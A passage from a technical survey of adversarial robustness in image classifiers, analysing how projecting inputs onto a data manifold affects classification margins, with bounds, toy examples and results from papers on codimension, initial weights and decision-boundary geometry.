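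We can compare 2L with the size of an image by rescaling the images so that their average length equals that of z, which is at least √(n − 1). For n = 100 and L = 1, the limit of 2L is about a fifth of the average image length. This limit applies to every classifier, with or without an embedding, because a classifier's margin cannot exceed its on-manifold margin.

This limit does not explain why current margins are small. For the CIFAR-10 generator, the estimated limit at the 25th percentile is 10% of an image's length, at least twelve times the on-manifold margin of any CIFAR-10 network in the table. The limit also may not apply to real photographs. A generator that uses a separate function for each class is not smooth in the required sense, and one that only approximates the real images gives a looser limit.

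### Where the nearest point jumps

An example with two concentric circles shows that the half-margin bound can be attained. One class lies on a circle of radius 1, the other lies on a circle of radius 1.3, and F labels both circles correctly. Each point is 0.3 from the nearest point of the other class, so m = 0.3. E sends everything inside radius 1.15 to the inner circle and everything outside it to the outer one. The label of F∘E therefore changes at radius 1.15, and the projected margin is 0.15, half of m.

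Projection gives every point a margin of 0.15 wherever F's boundary runs between the circles. If F changes its label at radius 1.01, projection raises the margin of the inner points from 0.01 to 0.15 and lowers that of the outer points from 0.29 to 0.15. So projection can nearly halve an ℓ2 margin on a curved manifold, which can't happen on a flat one. The smallest margin in the data set still rises to 0.15, and no classifier can have a larger margin at every point, because two points of different classes lie only 0.3 apart.

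The circle of radius 1.15 is part of the medial axis of M, the set of points with two or more nearest points on M, together with their limits. The distance from M to its medial axis, called the reach, is 0.15 here. When an input crosses the medial axis, its nearest point jumps from one part of M to another. If F labels the two parts differently, the jump creates a piece of decision boundary unrelated to F's own. The common centre of the circles is also on the medial axis, but it creates no decision boundary because all its nearest points are in the same class.

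Smooth bending costs much less than a jump. Take a single circle of radius R on which F's boundary crosses at a straight-line distance m from x, less than a quarter turn away. F∘E labels each point by its direction from the centre, so its boundary is the ray from the centre through the crossing. The distance from x to that ray is

m √(1 − m²/4R²).

If m is half of R, this is 97% of m. A short calculation shows that replacing R with the reach in the same expression gives a lower bound on the ℓ2 projected margin for any manifold, provided m is at most √2 times the reach. For larger m, the projected margin is still at least the reach.

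Chen and colleagues define the manifold margin as half the length of the shortest path along M between the classes. On a curved manifold, that path can be far longer than the gap an attacker has to cross. Suppose M is a letter C of radius 1 whose tips are 0.3 apart, with one class on the last unit of length at the upper tip and the other on the last unit at the lower tip. The shortest path between the classes runs around the back of the C and has length 4, so the manifold margin is 2. But a point in the gap projects to the nearer tip, so its projection changes class halfway across, and the projected margin at the tips is only 0.15. If F separates the upper half of the plane from the lower half, its margin at the tips without projection is also 0.15, so projection does not enlarge it.

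For the two circles, no path along M connects the classes, so the manifold margin has no finite value. To illustrate the curved case, Chen and colleagues draw a bent curve with a class on each part, where projection enlarges the margin. The new boundary lies where the nearest point on the curve switches from the upper part to the lower part. A straight-line distance such as the on-manifold margin accounts for this switch, but distance along the curve does not.

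### Codimension and sampling

The codimension of a manifold is the number of independent directions that lead off it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that high codimension is a main cause of adversarial examples. A network can classify every point on the manifold correctly and still misclassify points just off it, and each additional off-manifold dimension adds another direction in which these errors can occur.

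The decision axis is the set of points that are equally close to two classes and no closer to any other. If F labels all of M correctly, the boundary of F∘E is exactly this axis. In ℓ2, adding dimensions in which the data do not vary does not change the axis's distance from the data, so exact projection removes the problem of codimension.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested the effect on ordinary networks by placing two circles, of radius 1 and 3, in spaces of increasing dimension and training small networks on 1,000 points from each. The networks became steadily easier to attack as the codimension grew. At codimension 1, 88% of the adversarial changes were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle, compared with 11% of random directions. At codimension 500, 93% of the changes were, but this is not evidence that attacks are biased toward off-manifold directions, because over 99.9% of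 random directions in that space are equally close to perpendicular.

For photographs, M is known only through samples. The simplest substitute for M is the training set, which makes F∘E a nearest-neighbour classifier that gives each input the label of the closest training image. This classifier labels inputs near M correctly if the training images cover M densely enough. Let r be the distance from M to the decision axis, and suppose that every point of M has a training image of its own class within δ. An input at distance ε from its class's manifold is at most ε + δ from a training image of that class and at least 2r − ε from any other class. The nearest neighbour therefore has the right label if δ is less than 2(r − ε).

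Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare nearest-neighbour classification with an idealised form of adversarial training that guarantees the right label only within distance r of each training image. An input can be ε + δ from the nearest image, so the guarantee covers every input only if δ is at most r − ε, half the maximum that nearest-neighbour classification allows. For two parallel flat sheets with k dimensions, they prove that adversarial training needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many training images as nearest-neighbour classification for this guarantee, or 1,024 times as many for k = 20. Real networks do not behave arbitrarily outside the guaranteed balls, so the result limits what can be proved from the training images but does not predict robustness.

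The balls also cover very little of the space near the data manifold. In another experiment, the classes were two flat sheets, 20 by 20 and 2 apart, with 450 training points in total. With 500 extra dimensions, the general bound implies that balls of radius 1 around the training points fill at most 0.7% of the space within distance 1 of the sheets. Adversarially trained networks remained vulnerable to changes shorter than 1, and became more vulnerable as the number of extra dimensions grew. Even with 6,498 training points, they were less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450.

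On MNIST, adversarial images computed on an adversarially trained network, with an ℓ∞ size of 0.5, reduced that network to 0% accuracy, while nearest neighbours still classified 78% of them correctly. This comparison is biased towards nearest neighbours because the attack was oblivious, meaning that it did not take the nearest-neighbour classifier into account. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell designed an attack for that classifier, it fooled the classifier but not the network.

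The sampling requirement also rules this approach out for photographs. Placing a sample within δ of every point of a 20-dimensional cube with side length 10δ takes more than 10²¹ samples, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. An embedding for photographs has to fill in the manifold between the samples, which is why people train autoencoders and, more recently, diffusion models.

Even if M is known exactly, we still have to choose a norm for measuring the margin. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that for concentric spheres the best boundaries for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks differ, and that the difference grows with √d. With radii of 1 and 1.3 in 3,072 dimensions, their formula implies that the best ℓ∞ boundary comes within an ℓ2 distance of 0.014 of the inner sphere, while the best ℓ2 boundary stays 0.15 away.

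### Embeddings with errors

The half-margin bound extends easily to an embedding that returns a point of M up to η further away than the nearest one. The first term in the triangle inequality grows by η, so ‖E(x + δ) − x‖ ≤ 2‖δ‖ + η, and

projected margin ≥ (m − η)/2,

provided η is smaller than m. A real image usually lies slightly off the surface of images that an autoencoder can produce. The bound still holds if m is the distance from x to the nearest image on that surface with another label, and η includes the distance from x to the surface.

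For CIFAR-10, the bound needs a very precise embedding. The two ordinary networks in the table have on-manifold margins of about 0.1 to 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale, and η has to be smaller than these margins. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, an error of 0.2 changes each one by less than one step on the 0-to-255 scale. Projection onto the first 216 principal components moves an image by about 3. When η is too large, the theorem gives no guarantee, but the margin isn't necessarily small, because an error that shifts x and x + δ in the same way may be harmless.

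A classifier can also resist perpendicular changes at almost every data point and still be vulnerable to other small changes at all of them. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which all the data lie on a line segment of length 1 in the plane and belong to one class. The boundary of the classifier F runs far above and below the segment but dips close to it at many narrow, regularly spaced places. With 100 dips, only 1% of the points are vulnerable to a perpendicular change of size 0.01, but every point is vulnerable to a slanted change of that size because a dip is always nearby. Projecting inputs exactly onto the segment would remove this vulnerability, since F labels the whole segment correctly. If no point is vulnerable to perpendicular changes, Zhang and colleagues recover the factor of two. They show that the share of points that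 an attack of size ε can flip is at most the ordinary error rate plus the share with a misclassified manifold point within 2ε. Their proof holds only close to M, where nearest points are unique.

*Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-Loop Control* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2021) bounds the effect of errors differently, by following a change through the layers of the network. Its system has an embedding at every layer and adds a correction u to that layer's values. The correction is chosen to minimise half the squared distance from the corrected values to the layer's data subspace, plus (c/2)‖u‖², a penalty on large corrections. For linear layers, the correction leaves z∥, the part of the change along the subspace, as it is and multiplies z⊥, the perpendicular part, by α = c/(1 + c).

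In the simplest case every layer is orthogonal, which means that it rotates or reflects its input without changing any lengths. The squared distance between the corrected values and those of the clean image after t layers is then

α^(2t) ‖z⊥‖² + ‖z∥‖².

The experiments in Chen and colleagues' later paper use c = 0.001, so one correction shrinks z⊥ about a thousandfold and two shrink it about a millionfold, while z∥ stays the same. If a change has a perpendicular part of 0.4 and a parallel part of 0.3, its total length is 0.5, and the parallel 0.3 remains after one layer or fifty. According to the 2021 paper, repeated corrections reduce the error as layers are added, but in this case the first correction achieves nearly all of the reduction. The paper also notes that adversarial changes are mostly perpendicular. This is true of attacks on F, but an attacker who knows about the embedding can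 put the whole change into z∥.

If the layers are not orthogonal, the bound gains a factor for how much they stretch their inputs and terms that grow as they depart from orthogonality. Chen and colleagues extend the bound to nonlinear layers and curved manifolds, which adds an error proportional to ε² for a change of size ε. This error is small for small changes and gentle curvature, but the analysis does not cover jumps. The theorem requires M to be the zero set of a smooth function whose slope is never zero. No such function exists for the two concentric circles, because a function that is zero on both must have a peak or a trough between them, where its slope is zero.

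A trained autoencoder differs from all these idealised embeddings. Applying an exact projection twice gives the same result as applying it once, because a point of M is its own nearest point on M. An autoencoder that shrinks each image 2% towards the average shrinks it by about 4% when applied twice. Chen and colleagues concede that their nonlinear embedding may lack this property. They attribute the problem to the nearest-point map, but that map has the property, so the concession applies to the autoencoder that replaces it. They also found that using a less suitable autoencoder in front of a ResNet-18 reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 83.0% on clean CIFAR-10 images and from 82.1% to 53.6% under an oblivious ℓ2 attack.

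An autoencoder that reconstructs clean images accurately can still shrink the margin, because it can stretch distances off the manifold. Suppose again that the data lie on the first axis of a plane, and let an autoencoder compress (x₁, x₂) to the single number x₁ + 5x₂ and rebuild it as the point (x₁ + 5x₂, 0). It reproduces every data point, and applying it a second time changes nothing. But it turns a perpendicular change of 0.4 into a change of 2 along the axis. For a classifier that uses only the sign of x₁, the margin at (2, 0) is 2 without the autoencoder and 0.39 with it. The orthogonal projection would have kept the margin at 2. Chen and colleagues train their autoencoders only on clean data, where this autoencoder and the orthogonal projection give identical outputs.

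## What training does in directions the data never vary

Projecting inputs can enlarge a classifier's margin only if the classifier responds to off-manifold changes. Chen and colleagues' Proposition 1 assumes this response by choosing the hyperplane at random, but a linear classifier whose weights start at zero learns no weight in directions where the data never vary. Neural networks start from random weights. If the data lie in a flat subspace, training never changes the part of the first-layer weights perpendicular to it, so the network keeps a random sensitivity that projection can remove. Smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights also remove it, with almost no downside.

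### Weights that keep their starting values

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study a network with d inputs and m hidden neurons. Neuron i computes a weighted sum w_i·x and passes it on if it is positive, or passes on 0 otherwise. This rule is called a ReLU, and a neuron is active when its sum is positive. The output is

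N(x) = Σ u_i max(w_i·x, 0),

and its sign is the label. Each entry of w_i starts as a random normal number with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Each output weight u_i is +1/√m or −1/√m at random and never changes, so training adjusts only the first layer. The data lie in a subspace with r dimensions, which leaves ℓ = d − r missing dimensions. (This ℓ is a count and has nothing to do with the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.)

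As in a linear classifier, each training example x changes w_i by a multiple of x, or not at all if the neuron is inactive. So ŵ_i, the part of w_i perpendicular to the data, keeps its starting value. This also holds for deeper fully connected networks, because the argument needs only a first layer that multiplies the whole input by a weight matrix. Since ŵ_i·x = 0 for every data point x, ŵ_i has no effect on accuracy, and no test on clean data can detect it.

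Off the subspace they matter a great deal. At a data point with k active neurons, the perpendicular part of the network's gradient is the sum of u_i ŵ_i over those neurons. This sum has ℓ random entries of variance k/(md), so its length is about √(kℓ/(md)). Melamed and colleagues prove that

perpendicular gradient ≥ √(kℓ/(2md))

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). Suppose that CIFAR-10 lay exactly in the 216 dimensions that hold 95% of its variance, and that half of the neurons were active. The typical length would then be 0.68 and the guaranteed length 0.48.

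A steep slope doesn't prove that the label changes nearby, because neurons switch on and off along the way. Melamed and colleagues therefore construct a label-changing perturbation z directly. They add up the ŵ_i of all neurons with negative output weights and subtract those of all neurons with positive ones. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a step in this direction raises the input of every negative neuron and lowers that of every positive one. If the label is positive, the output falls until it changes sign. If the label is negative, the opposite step works. The length needed satisfies

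‖z‖ ≤ 8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

where k′ counts the active neurons whose output weights oppose the current label. Apart from its sign and length, the same z works for every data point.

The proof requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d), so that the small overlaps between neurons don't add up and cancel the effect. In 3,072 dimensions, this allows at most eight hidden neurons, however few dimensions the data occupy. Melamed and colleagues call the condition a limitation of their technique. The bound also has a large constant. If k′ is a quarter of m, the bound for the CIFAR-10 example is about 47 times the score, so even a score of 1 gives a bound longer than a typical image (about 30). The theorem does show how the bound scales with dimension. For a given score and given shares of active neurons and missing dimensions, the bound stays constant as d grows, while the length of an image grows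 like √d.

### Smaller starting weights and regularization

If the starting weights have standard deviation β instead of 1/√d, the perpendicular gradient is at most β√(2kℓ/m), with the same high probability, so dividing the starting weights by ten divides this bound by ten. With β = 1/(d√2), the bound is at most 1/√d, and Melamed and colleagues note that an attacker would then need a perpendicular change about as long as the image. For d = 3,072, this β makes the starting weights about 78 times smaller than usual.

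ℓ2 regularization adds (λ/2) times the sum of all squared weights to the training error. The data exert no pull on ŵ_i, so each training step of size η simply multiplies it by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, which are common values for CIFAR-10, shrinking the leftover weights 78-fold takes about 87,000 steps. That is some 220 passes through the training set in batches of 128, so an ordinary training run with regularization already removes much of them.

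Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on two data sets, dividing the first layer's starting weights by various factors. One data set consisted of random points on a 28-dimensional sphere in a space of 784 dimensions, and the other was MNIST reduced to its first 32 principal components. They then searched for label-changing perturbations at 200 points, using one attack confined to the data's subspace, one perpendicular to it, and one unrestricted. Smaller starting weights lengthened the perpendicular and unrestricted perturbations but had almost no effect on those inside the subspace.

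The results of this experiment apply to projection, although it did not project any inputs. When the data manifold is a flat subspace, the projected margin is the length of the shortest perturbation within the subspace that changes the label, and the margin of F alone is the length of the shortest such perturbation in any direction. Smaller starting weights therefore raised F's measured margin towards the projected margin, leaving less for projection to add. A five-layer network with every layer trained behaved similarly in a toy test with seven points on a line in the plane. Its boundary passed close to the points after ordinary training, but was almost perpendicular to the line when the starting weights were a third of their usual size.

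Where the network is locally linear, let a be the length of its gradient inside the subspace and b the length of the perpendicular part. Projection multiplies the distance to the boundary by √(1 + b²/a²). At a random start, b²/a² is about ℓ/r, which gives the factor in Proposition 1, √(d/r), or 3.8 for CIFAR-10 with r = 216. Training changes a but not b. If it makes a five times larger, the factor falls to 1.24. Starting with weights ten times smaller and reaching the same a would cut it to 1.003. Proposition 1's random-normal assumption fairly describes the weights in the perpendicular directions, but it leaves out everything the network has learned.

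The starting weights can't be zero, because the network would then learn badly or not at all. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues, 2025) discusses this trade-off for networks that classify the nodes of a graph. Its upper bound on the damage an attack can do grows with the size of the starting weights, and in its experiments the choice of initialization changed robustness by up to 50%.

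### How long the leftover weights matter

In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) argue that leftover weights are not the main cause of off-manifold adversarial examples. Under the usual logistic loss, a network's weights keep growing after it has classified every training point correctly. Lyu and Li proved that the weights approach a direction in which each w_i is a weighted sum of training examples, so it has no part perpendicular to the data. The leftover weights don't shrink, but they become negligible relative to the rest.

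The objection is correct in the limit, but the margin can approach that limit slowly. Suppose a linear classifier starts with weights (0, 3) and trains on two points, at −1 and +1 on the first axis of the plane. Its first weight grows roughly like the logarithm of the number of steps. With a step size of 1, the margin reaches 84% of the projected margin after 100 steps and 95% after 10,000, but needs over a billion steps to reach 99%. Projection would still add about 5% to the margin after 10,000 steps, and more with larger starting weights.

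Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, prove that a nonlinear network can be just as slow. Their network has two ReLU neurons, with output weights +1 and −1, and its only training points are again −1 and +1, now on a line. The best boundary is at 0, with a margin of 1. For almost every initialization that already classifies both points correctly, the margin after t steps is below 1 by an amount proportional to 1/ln t.

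The cause resembles the frozen weights. Write w₁ and w₂ for the neurons' weights and b₁ and b₂ for the constants they add. Once each neuron responds to only one of the points, training changes w₁ and b₁ by equal amounts and w₂ and b₂ by opposite amounts, so w₁ − b₁ and w₂ + b₂ never change again. The boundary lies at

(b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

The numerator settles at a value fixed by the starting weights, while the denominator grows only like ln t. In 10,000 runs with standard random starts, 2,368 networks learned to classify both points. Smorodinsky and colleagues calculate that about 10% of successful runs end with a numerator of at least 1, and a margin of 0.99 then requires a denominator of about 100. That would take more than 10⁴⁰ steps. A margin of 0.9 takes far fewer, roughly 100,000 for a numerator of 1, so the slow rate mostly affects the last part of the gap.

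### Directions that separate clusters

Haldar and colleagues propose a different source of vulnerability, one that remains even after unlimited training. Their data form K clusters, each belonging to one of two classes. Points within a cluster vary in the same r dimensions, apart from a little noise, but each cluster also has its own random shift in the full d-dimensional space. The shifts help tell the classes apart, so training puts weight on them. An attacker can then add the shifts of one class to an input and subtract those of the other.

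Haldar and colleagues prove upper bounds on the changes needed to flip a label in a fully trained two-layer network. If the shifts are about as long as the distance from the origin to a cluster's centre and the classes are balanced, the bounds are as follows, up to constant factors:

| Direction of the change | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular to the r dimensions | √(r/K) · √(d/ℓ) | √(r d log ℓ) / ℓ |
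| Inside the r dimensions | √(r/K) | √r |

As the number of missing dimensions grows, the perpendicular attack's ℓ2 size levels off. Its ℓ∞ size goes to zero because the same length is spread over more pixels. In ℓ2, the perpendicular attack is at most a constant factor shorter than the attack inside the r dimensions, so this theory gives little reason to expect a large ℓ2 gain from projection.

Projection may also fail to remove the attack. Real examples from different clusters differ along the directions that Haldar and colleagues call off-manifold. A flat subspace that contains all the data also contains these shifts between clusters, so projecting onto it leaves the attack in place. Projecting onto the r shared dimensions would remove the shifts, along with any information they carry about the class.

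This difference explains an apparent conflict between the two groups' experiments. Haldar and colleagues simulated data with r = 100 and trained networks with 2,000 hidden neurons. Making the initial weights a hundred times smaller than usual, or adding ℓ2 regularization, improved robustness only slightly. These remedies remove weights left over from initialization, but the attack used weights that the network had learned in training.

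Their image experiments added grey borders to MNIST digits, in one case raising the number of pixels from 784 to 1,156 without adding any information. Widening the border reduced the ℓ2 change needed to fool a convolutional network, until the effect levelled off. Robustness to ℓ∞ attacks also fell on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. An exact projection is trivial here because resetting the border to grey undoes any change an attacker makes there.

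A third experiment used photographs of dogs and churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. ResNet-18 networks classified about 99% of them correctly at each size, but were more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks at higher resolutions. The number of input values rose 25-fold, while one estimate of the data's intrinsic dimension rose only from 29 to 31. This fits the theory, but larger photographs also contain fine detail that a network can learn to use, and each of the network's filters covers a smaller part of the scene. The experiment can't separate these effects from the effect of adding directions in which the data don't vary.

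Real data also vary slightly in some directions, and training along these is slow. The largest variance in the data limits the step size that gradient descent can use, so learning along a direction with a thousandth of that variance takes roughly a thousand times as many steps. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, give the example of telling birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most of them, but a hummingbird's wings can be shorter than a large insect's, so the best classifier must also use whether the animal has a beak. Gradient descent is slow to learn this and meanwhile settles on a boundary that classifies the data correctly but has a small margin. Projecting onto the high-variance direction would remove the information about the beak. Much longer training helped in their experiments, as did second-order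 methods, which correct for differences in variance. Batch normalization, a common step that rescales values inside a network, reduced the benefit.

### Robust classifiers for low-dimensional data

Missing dimensions don't make every classifier vulnerable. In *Adversarial Robustness for Latent Models*, Javanmard and Mehrabi (2024) generate each example from r hidden numbers z, which are normally distributed around μ for one class and −μ for the other. In the simplest version, the input is x = Wz, where W is a d × r matrix. They study the boundary risk, which is the probability that a classifier labels an example correctly but gives a different label to some point within distance ε of it.

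For the classifier with the lowest possible error rate, the ℓ2 boundary risk goes to zero if ε becomes small compared with σ, the smallest factor by which W stretches any z. If every pixel keeps a fixed scale and W stretches all directions equally, then σ = √(d/r). Proposition 1 has the same factor for a different reason. Here, additional pixels repeat the same signal, so the classes move further apart while ε stays fixed. The ℓ∞ condition has an extra factor of √d, which cancels this advantage.

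A classifier that looks at a single pixel gains nothing from the repetition, and Javanmard and Mehrabi prove that its boundary risk stays above a positive constant in any number of dimensions. For a linear classifier with weights w, they show that the ℓ2 boundary risk goes to zero if

(ε/σ) · (‖w‖/‖Pw‖) → 0,

where P projects onto the data's subspace. The second factor is exactly what projection gains for a linear classifier, so large perpendicular weights can cancel the benefit of the repeated signal. Adversarial training removes them without knowing W. The worst ℓ2 attack lowers every example's score by ε‖w‖, and perpendicular weights increase ‖w‖ without improving the score of any example.

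Javanmard and Mehrabi's test on image data is much weaker. They fitted models with 1, 10 and 100 hidden dimensions to the 0s and 6s of MNIST, generated new digits, and attacked the best possible classifier for each model. For one generated 6 per model, the label changed when the perturbation reached an ℓ2 size of 22.6, 11 and 7, respectively. But MNIST images have an ℓ2 norm of only about 9 and no negative pixel values, so two typical digits are at most about 13 apart. Replacing the 6 with a 0 would therefore be a much smaller change than 22.6. They computed the attack on a separate neural network, and it was evidently a poor way to find the best classifier's boundary.

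### From flat subspaces to photographs

The frozen-weights argument doesn't carry over directly to deep image models. It needs directions in which the training images do not vary at all, and CIFAR-10's 50,000 images almost certainly vary at least slightly in all 3,072. It also assumes that the first layer's weights span the whole image, whereas convolutional networks slide small filters over it. A filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours has only 27 weights, and patches of photographs vary in all 27 directions, so training can change the filter in any direction. The argument also fails for the popular optimizer Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately and so generally takes the weights out of the span of the data.

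Curvature is a further obstacle, because the perpendicular directions on a curved manifold differ from image to image, so another image may change a weight that the first leaves unchanged. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem. Deep image models may still be sensitive to off-manifold changes, as Stutz and colleagues' attacks on letters suggest. But that sensitivity would have to come largely from what the networks learn, and smaller starting weights may do little to reduce it.

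Even the case for regularization is uncertain in such models. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes tests on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, trained on CIFAR-10 with increasingly strong weight decay (ℓ2 regularization). The results suggest that regularization can compress a network's internal features into fewer dimensions, where they overlap more and give attackers more to exploit. The simpler remedies, where they work, must be applied during training, whereas a projection can be added to an already trained network.

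## Distances measured on trained image classifiers

The formulas for linear and two-layer classifiers may not carry over to deep image networks, but we can measure how far a trained network's boundary is from real images and in which directions. On CIFAR-10, the distance between the classes would allow a boundary roughly forty times farther from a typical image than an ordinary network's boundary is. Changes that stay within an estimated data manifold have to be about four to six times as long as unrestricted ones to cross the boundary, so an exact projection might enlarge the margin a lot. But most of that factor comes from the estimated manifold having so few dimensions, and the estimates are poor.

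### Searching for the shortest change

DeepFool, a standard tool for measuring margins, treats the network as linear around the current point. It divides each rival class's score gap by the length of that gap's gradient, which gives the distance to the boundary if the network is linear there. It then steps to the nearest of these estimated boundaries and repeats until the label changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the most common attack, instead takes steps of fixed length that increase the network's error. "Projected" here refers to the limit on the size of the change, not to the data manifold. If PGD stops at the first label change, it can overshoot the boundary by up to one step.

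Both methods find a change to the input that flips the label, so the length of that change is an upper bound on the margin. To measure the margin within a subspace, researchers project each step onto that subspace. The ratio of a restricted margin to an unrestricted one could be too high or too low, because both are upper bounds. If the restricted search is worse at finding short changes, the gain from projection will look larger than it is.

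### The room between the classes

No classifier can have large margins everywhere if images of different classes nearly coincide. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) checks for this by measuring the smallest ℓ∞ distance between any two training images with different labels. Some classifier could have a margin of half that distance at every training image.

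| Data set | Smallest distance between classes | Half of it | Usual attack size ε | Half the distance divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 | 18 |

The last two rows leave out a few duplicated or very noisy images. Distances from test images to training images of other classes are slightly larger in all four data sets.

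Yang and colleagues prove that if the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class has no errors and a margin of at least r. This classifier is F∘E, where E is an exact nearest-point embedding and F makes no mistakes on the data, and its guaranteed margin is the half-margin bound. In principle, then, a projected margin could be several times the usual attack size.

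The measurements don't show that anyone can build this classifier, because they cover only the images in the data sets, and unseen images of different classes may be closer together. Using the training images in place of the full classes gives a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gets well under half of CIFAR-10's test images right. The ℓ∞ distance also depends only on the one value, out of 3,072, that differs most. Two photographs of cats usually differ greatly in at least one value too, so a large separation between classes doesn't mean that they are easy to tell apart.

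Ordinary training produces margins far smaller than the distance between classes allows. The standard CIFAR-10 network that Yang and colleagues trained classified 93.8% of test images correctly, but none of them under attacks of size 0.031. An adversarially trained network kept about 93% accuracy under attack on its training images but only 43.5% on test images, so the margins it gained around training images did not carry over well to new ones.

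To compare the separation with margins in the ℓ2 norm, we can use a conversion from *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*. It applies to a randomly oriented hyperplane, for which the ratio of the ℓ2 distance to the ℓ∞ distance hardly varies in high dimensions. The paper's formula is missing a factor of √d. As stated, the ratio tends to 0.80, which is impossible because the ℓ2 distance is never smaller than the ℓ∞ distance. With the missing factor included, the ℓ2 distance in 3,072 dimensions is about 44 times the ℓ∞ distance. Paiton and colleagues found that nearly half of their test images lie within an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 of a standard network's boundary, which corresponds to an ℓ∞ distance of about 0.0023. Half the smallest distance between classes is more than forty times this ℓ∞ distance.

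### Short distances in many directions

For a linear classifier, the argument for projection depends entirely on the direction of a single weight vector. With two classes, the boundary is a hyperplane with one point nearest the input, and the shortest label-changing perturbation leads straight to it. A second search, limited to perturbations perpendicular to the first, must fail because such perturbations run parallel to the boundary. With ten classes there are nine rival hyperplanes, so an exact search could find at most nine mutually perpendicular directions, ignoring the limits on pixel values.

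Paiton and colleagues ran this search on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all of which the networks classified correctly. They used two architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70, each with ordinary and with adversarial training. For every image, they looked for the change δ that minimised

1 / (classification loss at x + δ) + κ‖δ‖,

where κ sets how strongly the search favours short changes. The change also had to flip the label, keep all pixel values between 0 and 1, and be perpendicular to every change found before it. They stopped at 50 directions because of the computing cost, and had found all 50 for every image.

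The next table shows for how many of the 100 images the search found the boundary within each ℓ2 distance. These counts follow from the accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report for ResNet-50.

| Direction | Standard network, within 0.1 | Standard network, within 0.25 | Adversarially trained, within 1 | Adversarially trained, within 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 46 | 98 | 60 | 97 |
| 2nd | 34 | 95 | 40 | 94 |
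| 5th | 17 | 92 | 28 | 85 |
| 10th | 12 | 89 | 19 | 81 |

The distance grows slowly from one direction to the next. A flat boundary would produce this pattern only if the search was very poor. If a hyperplane lies at distance m from an image and ten mutually perpendicular changes of length 0.25 all reach it, then m is at most 0.25/√10, or about 0.08. The first search would then have missed a change less than a third as long as some of those found later.

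The boundary is also close between these directions. Paiton and colleagues drew random combinations of the directions and followed each one to the boundary. For one image and the standard network, the average distance in the 50-dimensional subspace was 0.093. Averages from this analysis are probably too low, because it left out boundary points with pixel values outside the permitted range. This excluded up to 60% of the sampled directions for the standard network, and the boundary is likely to be further away in those.

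Curvature measurements suggest how this fits with *Robustness of classifiers*, which found that deep networks closely follow the formula for flat boundaries in random subspaces. At every boundary point Paiton and colleagues examined, the surface curves one way in some directions and the opposite way in others. The curvature is much stronger within the subspaces their search found than within random ones. A boundary can therefore be nearly flat in most of the 3,072 dimensions and strongly curved in a few dozen, and a random subspace will mostly contain flat directions.

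This makes it harder for an embedding to enlarge the margin than the linear theory suggests. For a tenfold increase, the embedding has to remove every direction in which the boundary is close, because a single one left in the manifold would keep the projected margin small. That is still possible, because a 20-dimensional manifold leaves plenty of room for 50 such directions outside it. Paiton and colleagues did not estimate the manifold, so we can't tell from their distances whether the directions in which the boundary is close are on it or off it.

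Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and made it flatter, while the choice of architecture mattered much less. The paper describes its MNIST results as largely consistent with those on CIFAR-10, but the distances grow much faster on MNIST. For the standard MNIST network, the boundary was within a distance of 2 for 98% of images in the first direction, 51% in the third and 15% in the fifth. The search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the images. MNIST networks seem much closer to the linear case, perhaps because a linear classifier already does fairly well on handwritten digits.

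Another way to describe the boundary is by how much of it lies near the data. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* estimates this by drawing random points close to the training images and measuring the share that a quick attack of size ε can flip. For small ε, this share is proportional to the area of the boundary in that region. Among convolutional networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, those with less boundary near the data were more accurate, but fully connected networks did not show this pattern consistently. The method can't separate on-manifold from off-manifold directions either. A random point near a CIFAR-10 image differs from it in all 3,072 dimensions, so nearly all the sampled points are off the manifold.

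### Margins and the features a network uses

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) measured margins one subspace at a time. They first trained a network with ten hidden layers on artificial data in 100 dimensions. The two classes differed along one direction, and the other 99 contained only noise. The median margin was 2.5 along the useful direction, 12.4 within the other 99, and 102 within three random directions perpendicular to the useful one. The network had learned to be nearly insensitive to the noise.

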